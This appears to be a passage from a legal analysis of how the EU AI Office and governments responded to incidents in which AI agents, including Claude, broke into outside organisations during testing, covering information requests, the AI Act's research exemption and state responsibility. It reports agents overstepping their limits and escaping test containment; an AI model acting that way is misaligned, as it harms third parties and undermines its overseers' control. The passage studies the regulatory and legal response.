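The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A week later it confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki.

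OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It asks developers of the most advanced models, among other things, whether they run these models in environments that the models cannot break out of. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, companies that ignore such requests or give misleading answers face fines, and the AI Office can then examine a model itself, including its source code.

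As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

But the AI Act has its own gap, because it exempts research. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. The people who described the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The text partly supports both views. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but some of the models involved also existed in public versions. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although the drafters had in mind planned trials, not a test that reached the real world by accident.

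The inquiries are useful evidence about due diligence even if they lead to no further action. Within about three months of the Hugging Face breach, a foreign regulator was asking American developers how they contained their models. The United States has far more power over those companies, so it could not easily claim that asking such questions was impractical.

### What the silence of governments shows

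No government appears to have made a claim against another under international law over these incidents. Protests between governments are often confidential, so a government may have complained in private.

Public debate has mostly been about companies. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes changes that would make developers liable for what their systems do, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in their liability. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) comes closer to the question of states. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, he writes that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that loss of control raises harder questions.

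The silence is weak evidence that governments see no international duty here, although supporters of the gap view might read it that way. In 2018 the ILC concluded that a state's failure to react can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful, but only if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Austria and Germany had little reason to confront Washington over a defaced hobby site. A government whose citizens owned one of the organisations that Claude broke into might not know about the break-in.

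The silence deprives the coverage view of evidence it needs. Those who think, as Kenny does, that a duty of care must be shown to exist for each new field will find nothing in these incidents to change their minds. Britain had perhaps the best opportunity to provide such evidence. AISI told GitHub and other affected parties what its agents had done, which is roughly what a duty to warn would require. But it said it was publishing its findings so that others could learn from them, and did not suggest that international law obliged it to.

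Governments have not lost their claims by waiting a few months. Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, a state loses a claim through delay only if its conduct amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed. In 1989 the Pacific island state of Nauru sued Australia over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the island before its independence in 1968. Australia objected that Nauru had waited too long, but in 1992 the ICJ let the case go ahead.
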